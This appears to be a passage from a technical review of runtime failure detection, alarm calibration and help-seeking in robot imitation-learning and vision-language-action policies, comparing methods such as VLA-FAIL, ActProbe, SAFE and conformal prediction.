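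For vision-language-action models, taking many samples at each step is slow. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking how unusual the model's internal features are and whether each new plan fits the previous one. The feature check is closely related to a Laplace approximation for the network's last layer. Together, the checks added 1.3% to the time π0.5 took to choose its actions and 2.2% to the time X-VLA, a smaller model, took.

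The alarm's quality depended on the model. Seligmann and colleagues score alarms by the area under a precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On a benchmark of altered household tasks, the combined alarm averaged 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5. These scores also depend on how often each model fails, so the gap does not only reflect how well the alarm detects failures.

*ActProbe* (2026) predicts failure from the robot's actions alone, using their size and their consistency from one plan to the next. On tasks it had not seen, its score for early detection was 9.0% higher than those of earlier methods. The strongest of these was *SAFE* (2025), which learns from labelled successes and failures, then stops the robot or calls a person when its failure score passes a threshold. These methods no longer estimate a posterior over the demonstrator. That may be an advantage for predicting failure,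 because a robot can predict the demonstrator's actions exactly and still drop the object.

### Why an alarm can be wrong

The most dangerous error occurs when the ensemble members confidently agree on a wrong action. Seligmann and colleagues note that their method can miss a robot that stops early or doesn't follow its instruction, because its features and plans may both look normal. Adding more members would not help if they all learned the same mistake from the same recordings.

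The opposite error is to mistake valid variation in a demonstrator's actions for uncertainty about what to do. For tests on a real arm, *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adapted EnsembleDAgger to a diffusion policy by drawing three actions from it and using their variance as epistemic uncertainty. If the demonstrator grasps a cup from the left and from the right equally often, three samples from a perfectly trained policy will include both sides three times in four, so more demonstrations would not stop the robot from asking for help. Using entropy instead of variance reduces this problem but does not remove it, because entropy is higher for a demonstrator with eight good ways to do a task than for one with two.

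An alarm threshold has to be calibrated on whole episodes, not single steps. The racing tests set the threshold at the 98th percentile of disagreement over recorded steps. That may work for a reward, but an alarm with this threshold would go off at least once in 87% of normal hundred-step episodes if the steps were independent. *Conformal prediction* calibrates on whole episodes by comparing a new episode's highest score with the highest scores of earlier successful episodes. With ten earlier episodes, even a threshold at the highest score of all leaves up to a one in eleven chance of a false alarm in the next successful episode.

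Römer and colleagues prove a limit of this kind on false alarms but not on missed failures, and it does not apply to the time-varying threshold that gave their best results. Any such limit assumes that the new run comes from the same conditions as the old ones. If the scores follow a bell curve and a change of lighting raises them all by one standard deviation, a threshold set for 5% false alarms gives 26%. Retraining the policy also changes the scores, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of learning.

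### Caution and variety from one posterior

Demonstrator action coverage requires a policy to give every action at least a fraction γ of the demonstrator's probability, whereas the cautious imitator gives each action at most the demonstrator's probability. A policy that always acts can meet the second condition only by matching the demonstrator exactly, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The cautious imitator need not match exactly because it can ask for help instead of acting. It may give an action zero probability if one plausible demonstrator would never take it.

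*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the upper limit to RL finetuning. A common safeguard penalises the finetuned policy for taking actions that its starting policy makes unlikely. If the starting policy is the cautious imitator and α is small enough, then with high probability this penalty is at least as strong as one based on the demonstrator's real policy. PostBC instead widens the starting policy so that finetuning can try more actions.

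The choice between trying different actions and asking for help depends largely on how much harm an error would do. In the corn task, failures do little harm and the learner can use rewards to tell good actions from bad ones. But if each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of breaking the arm, the chance of at least one break would be 86% over the 2,000 attempts in some of Wagenmaker and colleagues' simulations, and later rewards could not undo the damage. Asking makes more sense in that case, provided that someone is available to answer. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) adds that a learner allowed to ask still needs a way to decide when to do so.

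A single system can both avoid disagreement and seek it out. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, train one policy to perform the task and another to explore, using an ensemble that predicts what will happen next instead of what the demonstrator would do. The main policy is penalised for entering situations where the ensemble disagrees. The explorer is rewarded for entering them, in proportion to how well the main policy is expected to recover afterwards. The explorer controls 150 of every 500 steps during training, and only the main policy remains in the finished system. The forecast of recovery is the weak point because it comes from the same learned model of the world, which is least reliable in the situations the explorer seeks out. On a real robot, a person would therefore still have to rule out irreversible errors.
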